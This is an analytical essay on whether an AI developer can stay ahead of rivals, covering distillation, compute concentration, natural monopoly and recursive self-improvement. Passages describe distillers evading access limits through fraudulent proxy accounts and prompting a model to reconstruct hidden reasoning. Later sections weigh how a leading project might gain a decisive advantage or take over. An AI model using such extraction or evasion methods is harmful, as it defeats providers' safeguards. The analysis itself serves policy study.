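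The American companies have far more computing power, and distillation is most useful to those who lack it. The agencies allege that MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. If so, the company thought answers from the newest model were worth considerable effort. Distillation has probably shortened the Chinese lag, particularly in coding and other agent work, but these sources don't show by how much. If the lag grows after American companies block more of the traffic, that would be evidence that distillation had been shortening it.

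### Which channels can a leader close?

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, but this gave it only limited protection against copying. Rivals could still buy final answers, and according to the agencies, some companies prompted a model to imagine and describe the reasoning behind an answer it had already given. DeepSeek weakened the protection further when it released R1 with open weights and visible reasoning. DeepSeek used examples generated by R1 to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, and anyone else could do the same without access to o1's reasoning.

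Companies can also limit who uses their models, but determined customers get around the limits. The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", which resell access and hide where requests come from, and proxy networks that manage tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. If 20,000 accounts together collected 4.3 billion tokens, each would need only about 215,000, which would not look suspicious for a programmer who uses an AI agent every day. The agencies therefore want competing providers to share information about suspicious customers.

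They also recommend giving suspected distillers worse answers without telling them. This could spoil a rival's training data, but customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of models built on distillation may not last as detection improves. He may be right about companies that need a constant supply of new answers, but a student model keeps what it has already learnt.

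Publishing less slows rivals by denying them the details. It did not stop DeepSeek from copying OpenAI's advance, because DeepSeek had OpenAI's general description, public research on reinforcement learning and its own experience. Developers can also raise pay to keep staff from leaving for rivals, but California, where most American laboratories are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor.

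A leader could buy exclusive rights to training environments or make its own. Lambert expects followers to have more trouble as the work moves from programming, where GitHub holds huge amounts of public code, to fields such as law, accounting and health care, where the data are more private. This way of copying may therefore become harder even if no one tries to block it.

Developers who release open weights can stop at any time, as Meta did with Muse Spark and Moonshot may be doing with Kimi K3.1 Pro. If others did the same, smaller companies, universities and the American firms that build on Chinese models would lose the most. The leading developers would lose little, since their own models are already ahead of the open ones.

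On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne, the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licences for open-source exports. Under these rules, foreigners could still study a Chinese model's answers, but officials could delay or refuse the release of its weights.

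A company cannot hide from rivals that a method works while it sells the resulting model. To keep that secret, it would have to hide both the model and its effects.

### Why catching up is easier than overtaking

A rival that copies an advance pays for fewer failed experiments than the developer that made it. Suppose ten approaches look equally promising, each costs $10 million to test, and only one works. A developer that tests them in random order will run five and a half tests on average, at a cost of $55 million. A rival that knows which one worked spends $10 million. Real announcements are less exact, but one that let a rival rule out half of the approaches would still cut its average cost to $30 million.

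This saving ends when the follower catches up, because no one is ahead to show it which approach works. It then has to pay for its own failed experiments, and its successes start to help others. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on breakthroughs made elsewhere.

Distillation is also limited because a student that only imitates its teacher's answers is unlikely to surpass the teacher, and it learns the teacher's mistakes too. Training against an independent check avoids this limit because the model can find correct solutions that no teacher has shown it. A follower can therefore imitate first and then use this kind of training to overtake the leader, but the second stage requires its own computing power and research. Google had both when it overtook o1 in March 2025.

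Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new method opens an era, and open models first fall behind and then catch up. They report that the time open models need to match an era's first closed model halves from one era to the next, but their figures for the last two eras show a smaller drop, from 8.5 months to between 4.8 and six. By the time open models match that first model, the leaders have improved on it, so the open models are still behind.

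The cycle keeps the gap small only while rivals copy methods faster than leaders discover new ones. If leaders find an important new method once a year and rivals need five months to copy it, they have the latest method for seven months of every twelve. If leaders found one every four months and copying still took five, rivals would never have the latest method, even if every secret got out.

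## Could concentrated computing power lock in a leader?

A rival that has copied a method still needs computers to use it, and a few companies own most of the suitable ones. A leader could stay ahead by buying up these computers, or an owner could determine who leads by refusing to rent them out. Neither has happened among the American developers. The owners rent to several competing developers, including rivals of their own AI laboratories, and the leading developers have had broadly similar amounts of computing power.

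### Who owns the machines and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total, equivalent to about 5 million H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of Google's capacity comes from TPUs, chips that it designs for itself.

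The H100 equivalent is a rough unit, because it compares chips only by their peak speed at one kind of arithmetic. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while compute measured in H100 equivalents grew 2.6-fold.

Use is less concentrated than ownership. OpenAI rents its machines from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon. Google and Meta own enormous fleets, but their AI laboratories get only part of them. Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, and both companies need many chips to choose the advertisements and posts that people see. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published these estimates for the end of 2025:

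| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported of the top three. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts that power into chips using the mix that Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives nearly the same figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic figure rests largely on an estimate of Anthropic's capacity that OpenAI, a competitor, gave its own investors in a memo.

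The five laboratories together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 16 million were operating worldwide if chips take three months to install after their sale, and 12 million if they take six. The five therefore used 38 to 51 per cent of the operating supply, probably less than half, and OpenAI used 11 to 15 per cent. The capacity the five did not use went to smaller developers, open-weight models, advertising systems, image generators and scientific work. A developer with enough money can still bid for some of it.

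### If one developer's compute grows faster than the world's

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's tripled in 2025. A developer that kept up this difference would take a growing share of the total:

share after t years = starting share × (4 ÷ 3)^t

Suppose it starts with 12 per cent of 16 million H100 equivalents.

| End of year | World compute (millions) | Developer's compute (millions) | Share |
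|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 16 | 1.9 | 12% |
| 2026 | 48 | 7.7 | 16% |
| 2027 | 144 | 31 | 21% |
| 2028 | 432 | 123 | 28% |
| 2029 | 1,296 | 492 | 38% |
| 2030 | 3,888 | 1,966 | 51% |

Epoch AI makes the same calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic together, starting from 20 per cent, and gets about 80 per cent within five years.

This probably will not go on for long, because world compute would have to grow 243-fold in five years, as the table shows. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, almost 1 per cent of world output. If each dollar buys 30 per cent more compute every year, as it has in the past, spending would have to rise about 2.3-fold a year to keep compute tripling every year. By 2030 it would reach about $28 trillion, a quarter of current world output. Epoch AI concludes that such growth would be feasible only if AI greatly sped up the economy.

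Slower growth in the world's compute would not by itself protect smaller developers, because a shortage of chips favours whoever can outbid the others. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If the world's total compute grew only 2.6-fold a year and one developer's compute still grew fourfold, that developer's share would rise from 12 to 50 per cent in a little over three years instead of five.

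Outbidding other developers for computing power takes revenue or patient investors. Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030, according to *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The $448 billion comes to roughly $105 billion a year, about 1.5 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Many of its customers pay by use and have made no long-term commitment. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on a leading developer's growth, but a few quarters of flat sales could change that.

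Since 2025 Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown faster than that of OpenAI, the leader. Josh You of Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, found that Anthropic's spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent about 42 per cent as much as OpenAI in 2025. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate close to $40 billion a year, against the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has planned for 2026. Anthropic had spent $433 million in 2023. It owned hardly any computers, but by renting them it increased its spending about ninetyfold in under three years. This is strong evidence that the companies that own the computers had not yet shut others out of the race.

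Two companies could still end up with most of the supply between them. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. He expects them to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, and the new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the old ones. His argument works only if their share of new capacity keeps growing, because taking half of each year's additions would bring them close to half of the total but never past it. Even if he is right, the two would be close rivals with similar resources, and neither would be locked in as the leader.

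### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Compute could also favour a single company by making large developers cheaper than small ones. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, while each answer costs a little extra to produce. The average cost of a unit of service is therefore

average cost = F/q + c

where F is the cost of training, q is the quantity sold and c is the cost of serving one unit. As q grows, F/q shrinks, so a company with more customers can charge less and win still more of them.

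Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe fierce competition among AI developers but argue that economies of scale and scope may concentrate the market later. Economies of scale are the effect in the formula. Economies of scope arise when one model can do many jobs. An earlier version, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), gives the example of a model that plans holidays and checks computer code for errors, so that both businesses share a single F. Vipra and Korinek expected a few players to supply the most advanced models. The later paper also warns of "tipping", in which a market swings towards one winner, and of companies that own several stages of the supply chain. It says that concentration could turn into an unprecedented accumulation of power as AI becomes more capable.

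Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that the fixed cost F is small compared with the market. They suggest that GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion to train and about $5 billion to serve to users, against annual revenue of more than $10 billion. They add that customers value differences between products, so many would pay for both ChatGPT and Claude even if one were cheaper.

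Under the formula, one company is always cheaper than two because the second has to pay F again, so the dispute is over how much cheaper. In a market of a billion units, Goldstein and Salib's figures give F = $1 billion and c = $5. But their F covers only one training run, and a developer has to pay for all its research. OpenAI's compute bill in 2025 was $16.3 billion, split about evenly between research and serving customers, or roughly $8 billion each. The table shows the average cost per unit when one, two or four equal companies share the market.

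| Assumptions | One company | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = $1 billion, c = $5 | $6 | $7 | $9 |
| F = $8 billion, c = $8 | $16 | $24 | $40 |
| F = $8 billion, c = $8, ten times the sales | $8.80 | $9.60 | $11.20 |

By Goldstein and Salib's numbers, a company with a quarter of the market has costs 50 per cent higher than a monopolist's, a disadvantage it could overcome with a better or merely different product. When all research is counted, its costs are two and a half times the monopolist's. If sales then grow tenfold while research spending stays the same, its costs are 27 per cent higher.

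Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, cite an estimate that frontier training costs have multiplied by about 2.4 every year since 2016, and argue that the laboratories must reinvest every dollar in the next model or rivals will catch them. They compare the laboratories with EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, spent all its revenue from the scanner on staying ahead, and needed rescuing by 1980. But at least one developer's revenue has recently grown faster than its compute costs. Anthropic spent about one and a half times its revenue on compute in 2025. According to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, it spent 58 per cent of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026, though that was up from the quarter before.

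Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that a follower doesn't have to pay the leader's F. They cite research which found that the compute needed to train a model of a given quality halves every eight months. They ask readers to imagine railways whose construction cost fell as fast, so that a competitor could lay the same track a few years later for a fraction of the price. After m months the follower pays

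follower's cost = leader's cost × 2^(−m/8)

which comes to 59 per cent after six months, 35 per cent after a year and 12.5 per cent after two. They write that matching the best model six months later is "cheap". On their own figure it costs more than half as much, close to the 65 per cent that Mansfield found for imitating industrial products.

A rival can save much more compute by settling for a model slightly worse than the leader's. If each tenfold increase in training compute cut a model's errors by 15 per cent, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would make only about 18 per cent more errors. Many customers would accept the extra errors for a lower price.

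Goldstein and Salib are right about most of the AI market, where a model from last year is good enough and many companies can afford to make one, but Korinek and Vipra are right about the frontier, which only a few companies can pay to reach and where a decisive advantage would have to begin. Neither argument leads to a single winner at today's costs. For one developer to win, research costs would have to grow so much faster than sales that the second-largest developer could no longer cover them.

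### Chips, factories and lithography machines

Goldstein and Salib leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis and concede that those markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, and it depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of the memory that AI chips need.

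TSMC's most advanced production lines have become the tightest limit on computing power. According to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, AI chips took 9 per cent of the output of TSMC's N3 process in 2025, and will probably take 60 per cent in 2026 and 90 per cent in 2027. Nvidia and the hyperscalers hold contracts for several years of this capacity, which a new entrant could not match in a reasonable time. TSMC and Nvidia also charge less than buyers would pay and ration their output, because they want the market to keep growing. Even an outsider with plenty of money may therefore be unable to buy chips.

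Rationing protects the several companies that already have contracts. Suppliers also have a reason to keep several customers, since a single giant one could force prices down or design its own chips, as several customers already do. Google's TPUs, built with the chip company Broadcom, are the most successful alternative to Nvidia's products. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100 equivalents of them in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Competition between chip designers makes developers less dependent on Nvidia, but not on TSMC or ASML.

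A war or blockade around Taiwan would be more dangerous for competition than any ordinary business decision. If new chips stopped arriving, each owner's share of the world's AI compute would stay roughly the same. The five American hyperscalers, which hold 71 per cent, would keep most of it for as long as the chips lasted, and developers who rely on renting would have nobody else to rent from.

### The gap between the United States and China

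Compute is divided far more unequally between countries than between American developers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips and machines rented abroad. A different dataset, which tracks where chips have arrived since 2022, puts about 10 per cent in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

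China has plenty of electricity but too few good chips, because American export controls keep out the best chips and the machines for making them. Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about a twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia. Shilov reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026) that in September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home.

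Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, gives a sense of the difference. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite photographs to count the cooling units on its roofs. The number and type of units show how much heat the buildings can shed, and so how much power the computers inside can draw, which is about 286 megawatts across four buildings. Cottier and Bye then worked out which Huawei chips would have filled the three buildings already running, and estimated their combined computing power at 81,000 H100 equivalents, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the upper end of the range would be only about an eighth. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028, and found only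 two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Chinese developers nevertheless trail the American leaders by months rather than years. One reason is that a follower's training run can be small. DeepSeek used about 2.7 million chip-hours to train V3, the base model for R1. Horinger could supply that many H100-hours in about a day and a half if every chip ran at full speed. Training today's best models takes far more computing power, but the example suggests that China's chip shortage is less of an obstacle to training one good model than to running many experiments and serving many customers.

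Chinese companies also rent machines abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts this capacity at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and projects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about twelve times the capacity of Horinger and roughly equal to what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Estimates of Chinese-owned capacity therefore understate what China's developers can use by perhaps half, as long as foreign owners are willing to rent to them.

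### Why concentrated ownership has not decided the race

Companies that own data centres rent them to rivals because it pays and because refusing alone would achieve little. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, an older data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, for up to $15 billion a year, even though SpaceX's own AI division competes with Anthropic. Refusing would have lost SpaceX that income, and it would have hurt Anthropic badly only if other owners had also refused or had no capacity to spare. Google and Amazon also profit from Anthropic's success because they have invested in it.

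The leading developers also have similar enough amounts of compute that the differences have not determined which model is best. At the end of 2025 the largest user had less than three times as much compute as the fifth-largest. OpenAI had about 50 per cent more than Anthropic, yet Anthropic had the top model on Epoch AI's index within the year. Grok 4 did not surpass GPT-5 either, although xAI used a far larger training run. Having two or three times as much compute matters little if, as in the earlier example, it takes ten times the compute to cut errors by 15 per cent.

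### How owners could shut rivals out

Some of the contracts that keep the race open can be cancelled. Either side can end the agreement between SpaceX and Anthropic with 90 days' notice, according to the Chinese news report *IPO前的军备竞赛！* (龙, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information. Colossus 1 equals about a quarter of the compute that Anthropic used at the end of 2025. Amazon and Google account for 11 of the 14.8 gigawatts that Anthropic contracted for in the eleven months to September 2026, so two companies, one of them a direct competitor, control about three-quarters of its planned growth.

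Anthropic is spreading its risk across suppliers. It has ordered chips from AMD, signed with Microsoft and several smaller clouds, and is investing with the start-up Fluidstack in data centres in Texas and New York. A smaller developer would be much less able to do this. The hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI suspects that buying by OpenAI and Anthropic was the cause. If those two take up the supply that others now rent, smaller developers could become weaker competitors even if no supplier refuses to sell to them.

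Google is best placed to try withholding computing power from rivals, since it is the only company that both owns a huge fleet and builds one of the top three models. It had about 4 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025. If it had given all of them to DeepMind, abandoning its cloud customers and advertising systems, DeepMind would have had 2.3 times as much compute as OpenAI. By the rule of thumb above, training a model on 2.3 times the compute would cut its errors by about 6 per cent, too small a gain to justify wrecking two very profitable businesses. Google would benefit more from taking machines away from Anthropic, at least until Anthropic found replacements.

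If AI systems did most of the research, chips could become worth more in their owner's laboratory than the rent they earn, because extra chips would work as extra researchers. An owner might then stop renting out its chips even if it had no wish to harm its rivals, and all the owners might reach that point at about the same time.

Governments can also order owners of computing power to refuse access, and the United States is doing so. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse, Huawei at the Lead* (Michael Parekh, 2026) describes how American authorities and AI companies moved in November 2026 against chip smuggling, Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips outside China, and distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, that will be evidence that access to American technology had kept them close. But because the three measures came together, it will be hard to tell how much of the change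 was due to compute.

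## Could AI that improves AI turn a small lead into a large one?

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on Hanson's blog whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would outpace everything else. Both expected an economy with intelligent machines to grow very fast, but they disagreed about where the growth would happen. Hanson expected the AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to improve together. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability", taking weeks or hours, in a single AI that would end up far smarter than anything else.

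Yudkowsky thought the gains would stay with one project, partly because AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that one could hardly use what another had learnt or adopt the changes another had made to itself. He also thought algorithms mattered much more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as smart as a person's. On these assumptions, a small group could make the crucial discovery on a cheap computer and keep all the benefit.

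Later events have counted against these assumptions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which scores the debaters' predictions after about 15 years, points out that developers have settled on neural networks, and mostly on the transformer, so an improvement to one model usually helps others. Progress has also depended on huge increases in compute. Yudkowsky did better on other questions. He dismissed Cyc, a hand-built database of facts that Hanson thought promising, and he expected AI to arrive before computer copies of human brains. The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall.

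Neither of Yudkowsky's mistakes rules out a local explosion today. Rivals can easily use an improvement to the transformer once they know about it, but its discoverer may keep it secret. The need for compute makes an explosion on a desktop computer very unlikely, but Anthropic and Google each have the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips.

Yudkowsky later asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead. Many theories of economic growth imply that it should, because they assume that knowledge makes it easier to produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was then growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia by 3 per cent, because China could easily adopt what others had already worked out. Large gaps did open between civilisations that exchanged little information, such as those of Europe and the Americas before Columbus.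 By this reasoning, self-improving AI would produce a runaway leader only if the leader's discoveries stayed inside the company for longer than it took to build on them.

### What a lag is worth when progress is faster

When progress is steady, the value of a head start depends on the doubling time. If capability doubles every D months and a follower is τ months behind, then

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(τ ÷ D)

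METR's time horizon is a convenient measure of capability here because it has grown by repeated doubling. *METR Time Horizons* gives METR's old estimate of the doubling time as seven months. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months. The one-month doubling time in the last row of the table is hypothetical. In each row, the follower is four months behind and succeeds at ten-hour tasks about half the time.

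| Doubling time | Leader ÷ follower | Leader's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.5 | 15 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.2 | 22 hours |
| 1 month | 16 | 160 hours |

The same four months are worth about half an extra working day in the first row and about four working weeks in the last. Epoch AI's index gives a similar result for the present pace. It is rising by 15 points a year, and roughly five points correspond to a doubling, which implies a doubling every four months.

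Faster progress increases the capability ratio between a leader and a follower who stays a fixed number of months behind, but it does not make that ratio keep growing. If capability doubles every month and the follower stays four months behind, the leader is 16 times as capable as the follower both this year and next year. For the ratio to keep growing, either the doubling time has to keep shrinking or the follower has to fall further behind in months.

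### When research feeds on its own results

Self-improvement could keep shortening the time a developer's AI software takes to double in quality. Suppose the developer has a fixed number of chips and its AI systems do all the research. Let A be the quality of its software, measured by how much research the AI does on those chips in a month. A better AI does more research, which produces a better AI. But each improvement usually takes more effort than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first.

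The balance depends on the return to research effort, r, which is the number of times A doubles whenever the total of all past research doubles. To double A, the developer has to multiply its past research by 2^(1/r). Its AI meanwhile works twice as fast as it did one doubling ago. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2

times as long as the one before. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and progress is steady. If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fades. If r is 2, each takes about 0.71 times as long, and progress speeds up without any new chips or researchers.

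The next table shows two developers with r equal to 2 and a first doubling that takes four months. The follower makes the same improvements as the leader, but four months later, and neither learns from the other.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader ÷ follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 6.8 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 8.8 | 8 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 10.2 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 11.2 | 32 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
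| 12.0 | 64 | 5.7 | 11.2 |

The follower never falls more than four months behind, yet in eight months its disadvantage grows from a factor of two to a factor of 11. This is the mathematical basis for the worry that a small lead could become decisive. When r is one half, the disadvantage shrinks instead. By the time the leader reaches 8, the follower has reached 7, so the same four-month lead puts the leader only 14 per cent ahead.

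Taken literally, the example with r equal to 2 produces infinitely many doublings in less than 14 months, which is impossible. Returns would have to fall at some point, if only because a chip can do a limited amount of useful work. The size of the gap would depend on how far the leader got before then. If both developers ran into the same limit, the follower would reach it four months after the leader and the gap would close, unless the leader had used those months to do something the follower could not undo.

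The explosion also has no visible starting point, even for a developer with r above 1. While people do most of the research, better AI adds little to the total effort, and progress depends mainly on the number of researchers and chips. The feedback becomes strong only as AI takes over more of the work.

### The work that people still do

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same loop, in which better AI and better algorithms each improve the other, and discusses what could weaken it. Human labour is one possible bottleneck, if AI can do only some parts of research.

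Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what happens if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, so that more code is useless without more of everything else. A researcher who used to spend half the day coding could then at most double their output, even if coding became instant. If people had to do only a tenth of the original work, output could rise at most tenfold. One reader of his post described something similar in product development, where AI lets a team test many more ideas but good ones turn up about as often as before.

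*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes improvements in efficiency, which increase the amount of research AI does on each chip, from improvements in capability, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. The paper assumes that research tasks are complements, meaning that plenty of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. Under this assumption, efficiency alone runs into a ceiling like Kwa's, and the ceiling rises only if the share of tasks that need people shrinks. A developer whose models came to need a tenth as much compute to run could therefore gain less than one whose models learnt to choose good experiments.

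METR's November tests suggest that much of the remaining work is of this second kind. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work, and to choosing a research direction, because success is slow to confirm or hard to define. The tests were small, and models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the results are fair evidence that people were still a bottleneck in late 2026.

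### Experiments need computers

Even an AI that could do every research task would need chips to test its ideas. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many good researchers but the same number of chips, most of the researchers might spend the day waiting to run experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Let K be compute, L research labour, and suppose both matter equally at the start:

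research output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If labour rises a hundredfold and compute stays the same, output rises about 30-fold when σ is 2 but slightly less than doubles when σ is one half. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When they are complements, the scarcer input limits output.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, compute and labour were substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing scale of the best AI systems and the rising cost of tests at that scale, compute and labour were complements. The same data therefore support a runaway process or rule one out, depending on whether researchers need experiments on full-sized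 models. Four companies over ten years are also a weak basis for predicting the effect of a hundredfold rise in research labour, which is far outside the record.

Tom Davidson, who studies take-off scenarios at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the compute limit is weaker than the pessimistic estimates imply. There are good reasons to partly agree. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments, as followers do when they know which approach worked. But neither improvement removes the limit. If the discoveries that matter show up only in the largest models, small experiments will not find them, and compute for the largest runs will still be scarce.

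If compute strongly limits automated research, the developer with the most chips for experiments would gain the most. The leading American developers are within a factor of three of one another in compute, so they would stay fairly close, while Chinese developers, with far fewer chips, would fall further behind. If compute is only a weak limit, the developer with the best model would gain the most, because it would have the best automated researchers.

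### Rivals speed up too

Several developers now use AI in their research, so it widens a leader's lead only to the extent that it helps the leader more than the others. *My picture of the present in AI* (April 2026) guessed that Anthropic was getting a larger speed-up from AI than OpenAI, and OpenAI a substantially larger one than Google DeepMind. It attributed Anthropic's advantage to having better coding models and adapting its work to them better.

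But the leader also sells its research assistant, so rivals can use it as soon as it goes on sale. The same essay raises the possibility that most of DeepMind's staff use Anthropic's models as part of a deal for computing power, and that Anthropic's public models are better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and puts each model on sale two months after its own staff start using it. Rivals who buy it are then two months behind in research tools instead of four. If the leader sold each model immediately, their only disadvantage in tools would be that the leader's own staff get discounts and extra computing power.

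Rivals can also keep copying the leader's results, so a follower does not have to make the same improvements unaided, as the one in the table above did. But the old pattern will hold only if AI speeds up copying about as much as it speeds up discovery. It may well do so, because reproducing a known result is a task with a checkable answer, and models already do best on tasks of that kind.

### Kokotajlo's argument about a slow take-off

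Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued that one project could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually over years. He reasoned that a technological lead is worth more when everything moves faster, so an advantage that once took decades to build might take only a few years. He also argued that the leader could keep its discoveries to itself while using everyone else's.

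He thought the rest of the world would find it hard to stop this because one company could keep secrets from the economy, while the economy had little hope of keeping secrets from a powerful company. Rivals could, in principle, unite against the leader, but they would have to hide their discoveries from it, and a coalition of many companies contains many people who might leak. The leader would need money while it sold little, and he pointed to AI projects that had run for years on money from investors or rich parent companies.

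His main critic in the discussion that followed thought he had the economics backwards. Most projects depend on other people's private innovations, which they pay for by selling their own. A project that sold nothing would have less to spend on chips and on other companies' technology, and would fall behind rivals that traded and reinvested the proceeds. If its technology made it far more productive than everyone else, it could already take over the world by selling products, without hoarding anything. A project with more compute than everyone else put together would already account for a large share of the world's spending, so it would resemble a coalition of states more than a company.

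How much a leading developer gains by hoarding its discoveries depends on its share of all new discoveries. Suppose five developers each make 20 useful discoveries a year and license them to one another, so each can use all 100. If one stops selling licences but keeps buying them, it can still use 100 discoveries while the others can use only 80. It then has 25% more than each of them, but it loses its licence income. If the leader had made 60 of the 100 discoveries, the others would be left with 40, and it would have two and a half times as many as each of them. The critic's reply is therefore strong in a close race, but it weakens as automated research raises one developer's share of the discoveries, which is the case Kokotajlo had in mind.

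The critic agreed that a major power might pull ahead of others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Kokotajlo agreed that a national government was much more likely than a private company to gain a decisive advantage. He also doubted that any company could take over the world by selling products, because it would attract attention and governments would nationalise or tax it, or rivals would copy it.

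AI developers have since behaved more as the critic expected. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models widely and use the revenue to rent computers. But investors also cover large losses, as Kokotajlo expected, so a developer that sold less could probably carry on for some time. His argument also does not require the leader to stop selling, because it could sell a model and keep the methods behind it secret. Distillation and the other ways of copying limit that option more than the need for revenue does.

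### Has AI already sped up AI research?

The best public evidence on this comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR sent a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff to work inside the company for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most contributors judged that Anthropic was improving its models on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025.

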